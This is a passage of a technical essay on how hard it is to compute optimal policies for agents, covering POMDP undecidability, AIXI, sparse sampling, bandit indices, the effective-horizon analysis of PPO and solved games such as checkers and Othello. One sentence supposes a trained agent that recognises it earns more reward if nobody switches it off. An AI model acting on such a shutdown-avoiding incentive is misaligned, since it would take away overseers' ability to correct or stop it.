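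If i = j, the environment tosses every coin 2i times, so the two verdicts are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, it tosses the red coin only 20 times and the blue and green coins 32 times each. The red coin is lucky with probability 2^−20, while the probability that blue or green is lucky is at most 2 × 2^−32. "Different" is therefore at least 2^11 = 2,048 times as likely as "same". The environment also tracks the difference between i and j modulo 12, which detects every difference that isn't a multiple of 12.

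The environment gives the verdict "correct" if every check in one copy of the record returns "same", and "incorrect" if every check returns "different". Both verdicts are extremely rare, so the agent has to repeat the whole record a huge number of times. The environment accepts at the first "correct" verdict and rejects if ten "incorrect" verdicts come first. For a true record, the two verdicts are equally likely, so the environment rejects it with probability 1/1,024. It accepts a false record with probability below 0.5 per cent.

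If the program halts, some plan therefore succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, whereas if it never halts, every plan fails at least 99 per cent of the time. Even a rough estimate of the best success probability would show whether the program halts, so no algorithm can produce such an estimate in every case without solving the halting problem, which is impossible.

The plans in this proof are extremely long. Rote estimates that a computation of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of the record, or about 8 × 10^60 for ten steps.

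With discounting, an algorithm can again get as close to the optimal value as we like, given enough time. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 66 steps are worth less than 0.01 in total, so an algorithm can ignore them and compare the finitely many policies for the first 66 steps. It may still be undecidable whether some policy is worth more than an exact threshold.

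### Settling for a good policy

Since finding the best policy is so hard, we might ask for a fast algorithm that always finds a fairly good one. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that this is usually too much to ask as well. For most of their results, the standard is a guaranteed fraction of the optimum:

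(optimal value − value of the policy found) / optimal value ≤ ε,

where ε is a fixed number below 1. An algorithm with ε = 0.9 would only have to get a tenth of the best possible reward. But if any policy earns more than zero, the algorithm has to find one that does, and it can already be hard to tell whether such a policy exists.

| The agent sees | Its policy can depend on | Number of steps | Could a fast algorithm always get close? |
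|---|---|---|---|
| part of the state | the current observation | finite | only if P = NP |
| part of the state | the current observation and the time | finite | only if P = NP |
| part of the state | all observations so far | finite | only if P = PSPACE |
| part of the state | the current observation | infinite | only if P = NP |
| part of the state | the current observation and the time | infinite | no, and neither could a slow one |
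| the full state, in a compactly described environment | the current state | finite | no |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that it equals neither NP nor PSPACE. The last row uses a different standard, which requires the policy to be within a fixed amount of the optimum. When the policy can depend only on the current observation, a fast algorithm that always found even a better-than-average policy would imply P = NP.

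However, agents that see the full state and have a simulator can use a useful algorithm that Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng called sparse sampling. From the current state, it tries each action a fixed number of times in the simulator. It then does the same from each state it reached, down to a fixed depth. Working backwards from the end, it averages over the samples for each action and takes the highest average at each state. The agent makes one move, then repeats the process from the state it reaches.

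If there are k actions and the algorithm samples each one C times, choosing a move takes roughly (k · C)^H samples, where H is the number of steps it looks ahead. This doesn't depend on the number of states, so an environment with 10^90 states needs no more samples than one with a thousand. But with four actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 100 million samples. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent has to look 44 steps ahead before the remaining rewards are worth less than 1 per cent of the maximum total, which would take about 10^70 samples.

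No other algorithm that relies only on a simulator can avoid this exponential growth. Suppose a maze has 44 left-or-right forks in a row, and only one of the 2^44 routes ends in a reward. If the simulator's output gives no information about the correct route before the end, the algorithm may have to try trillions of routes.

Sparse sampling therefore shows that a large number of states isn't enough to make good decisions hard to compute. When the agent sees the full state and has a simulator, the difficulty comes from long horizons in which early choices have consequences that only appear much later. The EXP-completeness result for compact descriptions also relies on very long plans. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk note that restating it in terms of discounted reward may require a discount factor exponentially close to 1.

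### Policies too long to write down

An environment with 2^300 states can still have a short optimal policy, such as "always do the same thing". Liberatore asked whether every compactly described environment has an optimal policy that is also compact, meaning a logical circuit of polynomial size that takes the state as input and outputs the action.

The answer is almost certainly no. Liberatore built an environment that generates random logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The agent bets on whether the puzzle is solvable, meaning that some assignment of values satisfies every condition. The environment then picks an assignment at random. A bet on "unsolvable" always earns a reward of 2. A bet on "solvable" earns 2^(n+1) if the random assignment satisfies every condition and 1 if it doesn't.

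With three variables there are eight assignments. If exactly one of them solves the puzzle, betting on "solvable" gives 16 with probability 1/8 and 1 otherwise, for an average of about 2.9. If none does, the bet always gives 1. The optimal policy therefore bets on "solvable" exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A small circuit for this policy could decide whether any puzzle of that size has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. If small circuits existed for every number of variables, much of the accepted hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which few researchers expect.

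Liberatore stresses that the length of a policy is separate from the difficulty of finding it. Whether a given program halts can be stated in a single bit, yet no algorithm can find that bit for every program. In the puzzle environment, by contrast, even someone who had the complete table of optimal actions couldn't compress it into a small circuit.

As with the maze of a trillion rooms, we can still characterise the optimal policy in a sentence, but we can't carry it out quickly.

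A simple policy also does almost perfectly in this environment. With three variables, each puzzle has 216 random conditions, and a given assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^216, or about 3 × 10^−13. Nearly every puzzle is therefore unsolvable, and an agent that always bets on "unsolvable" falls short of the optimum by less than 10^−11 on average. Other environments could have puzzles that are solvable more often, so this doesn't show that near-optimal policies are always short. But a proof that optimal policies are long doesn't rule out short policies that do nearly as well.

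Finding the best policy is easier, though still hard, if the policy must be small. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that with hidden states and a finite number of steps, the problem is NP^PP-complete, rather than PSPACE-complete as it is without the size limit. Roughly, a computer could guess a policy and then check it by counting how many of the possible outcomes are good. Liberatore likewise found that limiting the policy's size makes the problem easier when the agent sees the full state. The remaining difficulty supports the earlier worry that a designer may be unable to find a bounded-optimal program, even though one must exist.

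### Environments the agent doesn't know

So far we have assumed that the designer can describe the environment. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which Ngo used as an example of brute-force search, has to learn what environment it is in. Its hypotheses are all the programs q that could generate its observations and rewards from its actions. It discards those that contradict its experience and chooses the policy π that maximises

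Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π, q),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits and V(π, q) is the total reward that π would collect if q were the real environment. Shorter programs count for more, so a program of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one of 20 bits.

AIXI can't be computed because some of these programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can always tell a stuck program from a slow one. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI isn't even limit-computable. A problem is limit-computable if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if we can't always tell when it has. The halting problem is uncomputable but limit-computable, because we can guess "never halts" and change the guess if the program stops.

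They also showed that a version of AIXI that only has to be within ε of the optimum is limit-computable. The exact version has to choose correctly between actions whose values are almost equal, and its estimates might never settle which value is higher. A small tolerance removes this problem because the agent can then choose either action. The agent eventually settles on a good action, but the time this takes is unknown and may be enormous, so it is no use for decisions that have a deadline.

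AIXI is also a very demanding target, because it has to allow for every environment a computer could simulate. A robot that only has to learn the layout of an office faces a far smaller set of hypotheses. Leike and Hutter's results therefore rule out a fully general optimal learner, but leave open how well a machine could learn in the kinds of environment it is likely to encounter.

### Knowing the right features

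Engineers deal with huge numbers of states by function approximation, so we might hope that a good choice of features would make the problem manageable. Suppose the optimal value of taking action a in state s is exactly

Q\*(s, a) = w₁ · φ₁(s, a) + … + w_d · φ_d(s, a),

where the planner knows the d features φ and only has to find the d weights w. A problem with 10^90 states now has perhaps a few hundred unknown numbers.

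Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2021 that this isn't enough. In the worst case, a planner that relies on a simulator still needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features or with the horizon, whichever gives the smaller number. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a huge number of directions are nearly at right angles to one another. If the weights point in one of them, testing the others reveals almost nothing about which one. Weisz and other colleagues later extended the result to environments with only a few actions.

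Daniel Kane and colleagues later distinguished the amount of data needed to find a good policy from the amount of computation. They considered environments with deterministic outcomes, only a few actions, and optimal values that are linear in known features. A polynomial number of samples is enough to find a good policy in these environments. But no fast algorithm can find one from those samples, even using random numbers, unless NP = RP, which would mean that such an algorithm could solve NP-complete problems.

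These theorems suggest that a neural network's ability to represent the optimal values is not enough to make planning easy. However, they assume nothing about the environment beyond those values. Efficient algorithms exist under stronger assumptions, for example that the same features also describe how states change.

### From the worst case to the world

A theorem about the worst case covers an infinite family of problems, whereas the real world is a single case. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, so it makes no sense to call one fully specified question undecidable, even if nobody knows the answer.

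*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) shows that undecidability can arise even when everything about the environment is fixed except the probabilities of starting in each state. Rote constructs a seven-state machine for which no algorithm can decide, for every choice of starting probabilities, whether some sequence of inputs makes the machine accept with probability above 1/7. The result still concerns an infinite family of problems, because the starting probabilities vary.

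For an agent in this environment, though, the undecidability hardly matters. The inputs keep mixing the seven states, so every long sequence brings the probability of acceptance close to 1/7. The agent could therefore get within 0.01 of the best possible probability by trying all the short sequences. No algorithm can decide whether some sequence raises the probability above 1/7 by a margin that may be extremely small.

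Ngo's claim that the optimal policy for the real world needs infinite compute is therefore true for AIXI, and for hidden-state problems in which the agent can plan for an unlimited time. It is false for any finite environment in which the agent sees the full state, and for near-optimal policies in finite environments with discounting. Those cases require only finite computation, but the amount may be far more than anyone will ever have, which is enough to support Ngo's practical argument.

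Some real-world problems are hard in this way. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reading an encrypted message. Cryptographers choose codes that would take longer than the age of the universe to break with the best known methods. An exactly optimal policy would break the code whenever that was possible in principle and worth doing, while any real agent would look for a stolen password or give up. It is therefore very plausible that the exact optimum for the world is out of reach, although no theorem about families of problems of growing size strictly implies this.

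But how much reward an agent loses by giving up on hard problems depends on how often they come up and how much reward solving them brings. The agent loses almost nothing in Liberatore's environment, but it may lose nearly everything if its only job is to break codes. To apply complexity theory to a particular environment, we would need to know how much of the available reward depends on solving hard problems, and we can't learn that from the theorems.

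The same limits apply to every physical process that produces policies, including neural network training. If P ≠ NP, no feasible training method can produce optimal policies across all of these families of environments. This strengthens Ngo's case that trained agents will differ from optimal ones, but it doesn't show how they will differ. For example, an agent that can't break a code may still recognise that it will earn more reward if nobody switches it off.

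Lusena and colleagues advise developers not to look for an algorithm that guarantees both speed and a near-optimal policy. They add that existing algorithms achieve both on many problems and lack only a guarantee for all of them. For example, one maze that researchers have used as a test needs only one bit of memory for an optimal policy. They conclude that testing an algorithm on actual problems may be the most appropriate way to judge how good its policies are, at least for anyone who wants an answer in a reasonable time.

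## Environments whose optimal policies can be described or found

Worst-case theorems describe the hardest problems in a large family. Some other environments have too many states to list, but their optimal policies can be written in one line. In many short video games, ordinary learning algorithms find an exactly optimal policy without a formula, and researchers have begun to work out why.

### One multiplication for infinitely many states

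Suppose a boat is x metres from a buoy, where x can be any real number. At each step the agent chooses a push u, which moves the boat to x + u. The step has a cost of x² + u², which grows with the boat's distance from the buoy and the strength of the push. Engineers call this linear-quadratic control because the next state is a linear function of x and u and the cost is a quadratic one. The agent aims to minimise the total undiscounted cost over an endless run.

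Let us guess that the lowest total cost from x is P · x² for some number P. The Bellman equation then becomes

P · x² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P · (x + u)² ].

The expression in brackets is a parabola in u with its minimum at u = −P · x/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to P² = P + 1. The positive solution is about 1.618, so the optimal push is about −0.618x in each of the infinitely many states x.

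From x = 10, the agent first pushes by −6.18, and its total cost is about 162. The total would be 200 if it went straight to the buoy, and about 167 if it halved the distance at every step.

The method also works with many variables. With 300 state variables and 300 controls, the policy is a grid of only 90,000 numbers. If random gusts with an average of zero also move the boat, the same push still gives the lowest average cost per step, because the gusts add the same amount to the expected cost whatever the agent does.

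However, the formula depends on the exact form of the problem. If the engine can't push harder than 1, a push of −6.18 is impossible. With several variables, a limit like this can split the optimal policy into a huge number of regions, each with its own formula.

### Stock levels and slot machines

In inventory control, the optimal policy is often a threshold. Suppose a shop orders stock every morning, and delivery is free and immediate. Each unsold item costs 1 to keep overnight, and each item a customer has to wait for costs 3 per day. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9.

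A seventh item in stock saves 3 with probability 0.3 and costs 1 with probability 0.7, an expected gain of 0.2. An eighth saves 3 with probability 0.2 and costs 1 with probability 0.8, an expected loss of 0.2, so the shop should order enough each morning to bring its stock up to 7. No long-term plan can beat this rule, because a shop that follows it never starts a day with more than 7 items and can always return to the cheapest level.

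Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that if each delivery has a fixed charge, the best rule for restocking a shop has two thresholds. The shop waits until its stock falls to the lower one, then orders enough to bring it up to the higher one. But if deliveries take a week and customers who find an empty shelf go elsewhere, the best order also depends on everything already on its way, and in general no simple threshold rule is optimal.

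Bandit problems take their name from slot machines. An agent has several machines, or arms, and pulls one at each step. The pull pays a reward and may change the state of that arm, while all the others stay as they were. Twenty arms with ten states each give an environment of 10^20 states. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that the agent can nevertheless assess each arm separately, by giving it the index

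G = max over τ of E[ Σ γ^t · R_t ] / E[ Σ γ^t ].

Here τ is a rule for when to stop pulling the arm, R_t is the reward from pull t, and both sums run over the pulls before stopping. The index is the best average reward per discounted pull that the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to stop. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and one arm gives a reward of 1 on every pull. A second arm gives 0 on the first pull, 3 on the second and 0 after that. The second arm's index is (0.9 × 3)/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.42, which is higher than the first arm's index of 1, so the agent should pull the second arm twice and then switch to the first. The total discounted reward is then 2.7 + 8.1 = 10.8, compared with 10 for always pulling the first arm.

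A bandit problem with twenty arms of ten states each needs only 200 indices. The indices are also fairly quick to compute. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than the cube of the number of states.

### When the waiting arms change

Gittins's rule works because an arm's state doesn't change while the agent plays other arms, so waiting only delays its rewards. In 1988, Peter Whittle considered restless bandits, in which arms can change even when the agent isn't playing them.

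Suppose an agent can pick one apple tree a day. One tree has 4 ripe apples, another has 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the apples keep, the agent should start with the 4-apple tree, because 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7 and 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6. If the 3 apples will rot overnight, starting with the 4-apple tree gives only 4, while starting with the 3-apple tree still gives 6.6. The agent can then no longer judge each tree by itself, because what it loses by picking one first depends on what will happen to the other.

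With this change, the short exact answer no longer holds. According to *A Restless Bandit Model for Resource Allocation, Competition and Reservation* (2018), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that solving restless bandits is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as planning with hidden states over a finite number of steps.

Whittle also proposed an index for restless arms. An arm's index is the payment for leaving it alone that would make the agent indifferent between leaving it and pulling it. In the orchard, the indices are 4 and 3, so Whittle's rule starts with the wrong tree. But Whittle conjectured that the rule approaches the optimum as the number of arms grows, and Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss proved this in 1990 under mild conditions. An agent can therefore have a simple, nearly optimal rule for a problem whose exact solution is too hard to compute.

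### Tables for 155 games

A few games, such as Nim, have exact formulas too, but nobody has one for Pong. Learning algorithms nevertheless play some video games perfectly, at least for short stretches, and fail completely at others. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) investigates why, and introduces a dataset called BRIDGE for that purpose. The dataset contains complete tables of states, actions and rewards for 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen game collection, and 33 small grid worlds.

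Their program started from the first state of each game and tried every action in every state it reached. In Pong, it tried more than 20,000 state-action pairs per second on 64 processor cores. The finished tables range from a few dozen states to tens of millions, although the paper's introduction gives the largest as over 100 million. The table for Pong limited to 100 steps has about 35 million.

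With a full table, a computer can calculate the optimal policy exactly and compare it with other policies. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with random play. The random-play value of an action is the average total reward if the agent takes that action and then acts at random until the episode ends. In about two thirds of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest random-play value is optimal.

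In a corridor with a reward at one end, a player who wanders at random is more likely to find the reward soon if he starts near it. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves that, in a grid world of this kind, the value of a position under random play falls with its distance from the goal. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring position with the highest value therefore goes straight to the reward.

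Random play undervalues a good move that needs a precise follow-up. Suppose a game lasts three steps and has two buttons, left and right. Pressing right first gives a reward of 0.75 immediately and nothing later. Pressing left first gives a reward of 1 at the end, but only if the next two presses follow one particular sequence. Random play produces that sequence a quarter of the time, so left has a random-play value of 0.25, and an agent that relies on these values wrongly chooses right.

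In each environment, Laidlaw and colleagues also ran five million steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training neural networks by reinforcement learning.

| Choosing the highest random-play value is | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| optimal | 80 environments | 24 environments |
| not optimal | 15 environments | 36 environments |

PPO found an optimal policy in 77 per cent of the environments where always choosing the action with the highest value under random play is optimal, and in 29 per cent of the others. This property is therefore a good predictor of PPO's success, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the 15 environments where PPO succeeded without it, combining the random-play values with a few steps of lookahead was also enough to find an optimal policy.

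Trained agents do sometimes match the optimum exactly, although Ngo's contrast between optimal policies and trained agents might suggest otherwise. But in a deterministic game, an agent can do this by learning a single optimal sequence of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues checked only whether agents earned the highest possible total reward, so an agent that did could still act badly in states it never reached.

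### Greedy Over Random Policy

To explain these results, Laidlaw and colleagues studied a very simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, the number k of steps to look ahead and the number m of random games to play for each possibility. At each step of the game, GORP does the following:

1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, it plays m games from the start. In each game it repeats the actions it has already settled on, takes the k actions in the sequence, and then acts at random until the end.
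3. It averages the reward that each sequence earned from the current step onward.
4. It settles on the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

In the three-step game with two buttons, the left-hand button has a value of 0.25 when k = 1 and 0.5 when k = 2, so GORP still chooses the right-hand one. When k = 3 the value is 1, and GORP finds the best sequence.

If a game lasts T steps and has A possible actions, GORP plays m games of T steps for each of A^k sequences, and it does this T times. The total is T² · A^k · m steps. To express this as one exponent, Laidlaw and colleagues define

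H = k + log_A m,

so that the total becomes T² · A^H. For each k, m is the smallest number of random games that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that any choice of k gives. With four actions, looking one step ahead and playing 64 random games per action gives H = 1 + 3 = 4.

For comparison, the worst case is a game like the earlier maze of forks, where only one sequence of actions earns a reward. To have an even chance of finding it, an algorithm must try about half of all sequences, which takes about

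T · A^T / 2

steps. With A = 4 and T = 10, this comes to about 5.2 million. For the first ten steps of the Atari game Breakout, which also has four actions, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that H is at most 4.1. GORP therefore needs no more than about 29,000 steps.

The gap widens quickly in longer games. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and has three possible actions. The worst-case figure for the first 50 steps of the game is more than 10^25. A simple bound on H is 10.2, which corresponds to about 180 million steps of training. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

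H depends on how clearly random play separates good actions from bad ones. If every correct action earns a point, H barely grows with the length of the game. It stays just as low if the game awards all those points at the end, because the random games run to the end and include them. But if only one complete sequence of actions earns anything, H is about as large as T. Random play still ranks the actions correctly, but the difference is so small that an algorithm needs an enormous number of games to detect it.

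This helps to explain why PPO failed in 24 environments where choosing the action with the highest value under random play is optimal. One of them covers fifteen steps of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with eighteen possible actions. The bound on H there is 8.2, which corresponds to about four trillion steps.

Across BRIDGE, estimates based on the effective horizon were much closer to PPO's training time than those from the worst-case formula. In the environments PPO solved, their rank correlation with the number of steps it needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 31, compared with 72 billion for the worst-case formula. With the best cut-off, the estimates also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed in 86 per cent of environments, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing success.

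### Adding chance

GORP settles on a fixed list of actions, so it works poorly when the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore made a second version of the 155 environments. At each step, the game has a 25 per cent chance of ignoring the player's choice and repeating the previous action. In more than half of these environments, choosing actions by their value under random play still achieves at least 95 per cent of the possible improvement from the worst total reward to the best.

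They also replaced GORP with SQIRL, an algorithm that plays at random and trains a neural network to predict the total reward that follows each action, then improves those predictions with up to four rounds of lookahead. Because the network can generalise, SQIRL doesn't have to revisit exactly the same state repeatedly. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN solved 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those in which both failed.

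SQIRL explores only by acting at random after the steps it has already learned, yet it can do nearly as well as DQN. This is good evidence that the effective horizon is often low even in stochastic environments. However, SQIRL had an advantage because its designers searched for the best k and m in each environment separately but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly.

### Longer games

Most of the evidence comes from very short games. Laidlaw and colleagues cut each game off after 10 to 200 steps to keep the tables manageable. A step in most of the Atari games lasts half a second, so ten steps are five seconds of play. A policy that is optimal for those five seconds may be a poor start to a whole game.

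The effective horizon, H, can also grow rapidly as games get longer. For Breakout, the upper bound on H rises from 4.1 for ten steps to 114.9 for 200 steps, and an H of 114.9 would mean about 10^74 steps of training. For Pong, the bound rises from 3.2 for 20 steps to 70.1 for 100 steps. The true values may be lower, but the bounds give no reason to expect H to stay small in long games.

The effective horizon can overestimate how hard a game is for a neural network. In a 30-step version of Pong, it predicts that learning will take about 5 billion steps, and GORP needed more than 80 million. PPO and DQN, which train neural networks, each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned how to hit the ball once and reused that skill in every rally, whereas GORP has to work out each step separately.

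Nobody could build tables for full-length Atari games, so we can compare the algorithms' scores but don't know how close any of them came to optimal play. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games, and beat one of them in another three. In the later study of games with chance, SQIRL beat both in three of six games and lost to both in two. The simple algorithms therefore remain competitive in games of up to half an hour.

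The choice of games probably also makes the algorithms look better than they are. Game designers usually want beginners to make some progress, and a benchmark on which every algorithm scores zero is of little use to researchers. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out any environment in which all sequences of actions earn the same total, which excludes games where the player can't reach any reward in time. They adjusted the length of *Montezuma's Revenge* until the player could earn something.

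### Tasks outside games

We can't calculate the effective horizon of running a hospital or writing a large program, because the calculation requires a full table of states. The evidence on real tasks is therefore mostly indirect.

Language models can be trained to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning. Each action adds a piece of text called a token, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An action's random-play value is the probability of reaching a correct answer if all later tokens are chosen at random. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that choosing the action with the highest random-play value is always optimal in this setting. As long as a correct answer is still possible, at least one action has a value above zero. The agent picks such an action every time,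 so a correct answer remains possible.

He et al. infer that mathematical reasoning has a simpler structure than researchers commonly assume. But the theorem doesn't make the values of random play easy to estimate. If there are 50,000 possible tokens and the only correct answer is ten tokens long, random typing produces it with a probability of about 10^−47. As in the game where only one sequence earns a reward, these values identify the best action in theory, but random play finds the reward too rarely for anyone to estimate them in practice.

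Their working algorithm, ROVER, avoids this problem by starting from a language model already trained on a lot of text. They report that, on three sets of competition problems, the share it solved on the first attempt was 8.2 percentage points higher than with existing methods. This is evidence that simple training can work well from a good starting point, but it doesn't measure the effective horizon.

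How quickly an agent learns can depend heavily on its starting policy. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with ten options at each, and gives a reward only if every choice is right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10^20 attempts, while one that picks the right option 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 87. In BRIDGE, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced random play with policies trained on human play or on similar levels, and recalculated the effective horizon. The new values predicted how much faster or slower PPO would learn from the same starting policies.

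The effective horizon of a real task therefore depends on what the agent can already do. For an agent that starts from nothing, most valuable tasks probably have a very long effective horizon, because random actions don't produce working software or build a company. For a system that already succeeds occasionally, the horizon may be short enough for training to find a much better policy. Researchers could estimate the horizon for a particular task by recording how often the system succeeds before training and how much each early choice changes that rate.

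## How close game-playing programs come to perfect play

Laidlaw and colleagues could tell when a program had found an optimal policy because they had shortened their video games enough to tabulate every state. Nobody can do this for a whole game of chess or Go, but researchers have worked out perfect play for some smaller games and for chess positions with few pieces left. They can test a trained program on positions whose best moves they know and count its mistakes.

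In a two-player game, a perfect player gets the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. An optimal policy can differ from perfect play when the opponent always runs the same program, because that program is then effectively part of the environment. The optimal policy is whatever scores best against it, even a trick that would fail against any other opponent.

### What it means to solve a game

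An ultra-weak solution proves who wins under perfect play but gives no method of winning. In the board game Hex, for example, players take turns to place stones, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy and win, so the second player can't have one. Hex has no draws, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but we can't extract it from the proof.

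A weak solution includes a strategy that gets the right result from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution gives the right move in every position that can arise, including those a perfect player would never reach. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) suggests the term "semi-strong" for software that always makes the best move and therefore takes advantage of its opponent's blunders. A program with only a weak solution to a drawn game might still draw after its opponent blunders.

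Even a strong solution isn't always the best guide to beating people. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) notes that in many theoretically drawn positions, one player is a single small mistake away from a lost game. A program that treats all draws alike won't steer a human opponent into these positions.

### Checkers, poker and Othello

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a weak solution of checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until the lines of play they needed reached the database. The project began in 1989 and used about 200 computers at its peak.

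Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The players can't see each other's cards, so a perfect player has to bluff at random with the right probabilities. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy that is very close to perfect. Averaged over the two seats, even the best possible opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. Someone who played against it for 12 hours a day for 70 years couldn't be statistically confident of having an edge. The computation took 4,800 processor cores about 68 days.

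Othello is much larger, with about 10^28 positions. Takizawa reports that perfect play leads to a draw here too. His proof uses a shortcut common to weak solutions. With ten possible moves at each of 58 turns, there are 10^58 possible games. But a proof that Black can at least draw only has to cover one good move at each of Black's turns and all ten moves at each of White's. That leaves about 10^29 games, many of which pass through the same positions.

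Takizawa first listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images once, and had Edax, a strong Othello program, estimate the outcome of each. He then picked 2,587 of them whose estimated outcomes, if correct, would prove that the whole game is a draw. To confirm these estimates, he used a modified Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which meant searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed he gives, this would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core roughly 1,300 years.

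Much of the work went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead. The proof had to cover them because that advantage was only an estimate.

He describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because Edax still needs a lot of computation to find the perfect move in some positions with 36 empty squares. He says he can't entirely rule out hardware errors, but he used error-correcting memory and published his code and data so that others can check them.

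### Chess and Go

Chess, checkers and Go (under Japanese rules) are EXP-complete on boards of growing size, so no polynomial-time algorithm can work out who wins from every position. This doesn't rule out solving the games at the fixed sizes people play, and Schaeffer's team has solved checkers on the usual 8 × 8 board.

Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and Go on the standard 19 × 19 board has about 2 × 10^170. Nobody knows the result of perfect play from the starting position of either game. Takizawa speculates that chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thinks this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

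Even 9 × 9 Go has not been solved. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has been used to produce a book of openings for that board. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most lines listed as draws have remained stable, but the evaluations of some other lines have changed a great deal since the 2024 version.

In chess, captures make the game simpler as it goes on, so programmers can solve it backwards from the end. An endgame tablebase is a strong solution for all positions with a few pieces. To build one, a program uses a two-player form of value iteration. It lists every position and marks each checkmate as lost for the checkmated player. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can't mark any more positions, and those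 left unmarked are draws.

Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. About 424 trillion distinct positions have exactly seven pieces. A supercomputer at Moscow State University computed the first complete set in 2012. That set took up about 140 terabytes, and a later format stores less detailed information in about 18 terabytes. Programmers are working on the eight-piece tablebases.

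### Testing Leela Chess Zero

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

Programs of this kind contain a neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win. The program combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many simulations that each extend one line of play a little further. In position s, a simulation follows the move a with the highest

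Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy gives that move. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, N(s, a) is the number that went on to choose a, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula raises the score of promising moves that have rarely been tried, so the search explores them more. After the simulations, the program plays the move it tried most often.

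Haque and colleagues tested all three-piece and four-piece positions in which a wrong move could change the outcome, except trivial endgames. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their strong network had a self-play Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 3062. The weak one, from early in training, was rated 1717. They tested each network by itself and with 400 simulations per move.

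In about 54,000 positions with three pieces, the strong network made 5 mistakes without search and none with it. The table shows the number of mistakes in positions with four pieces, two of which are always kings.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network | Weak, with search | Strong network | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
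| queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

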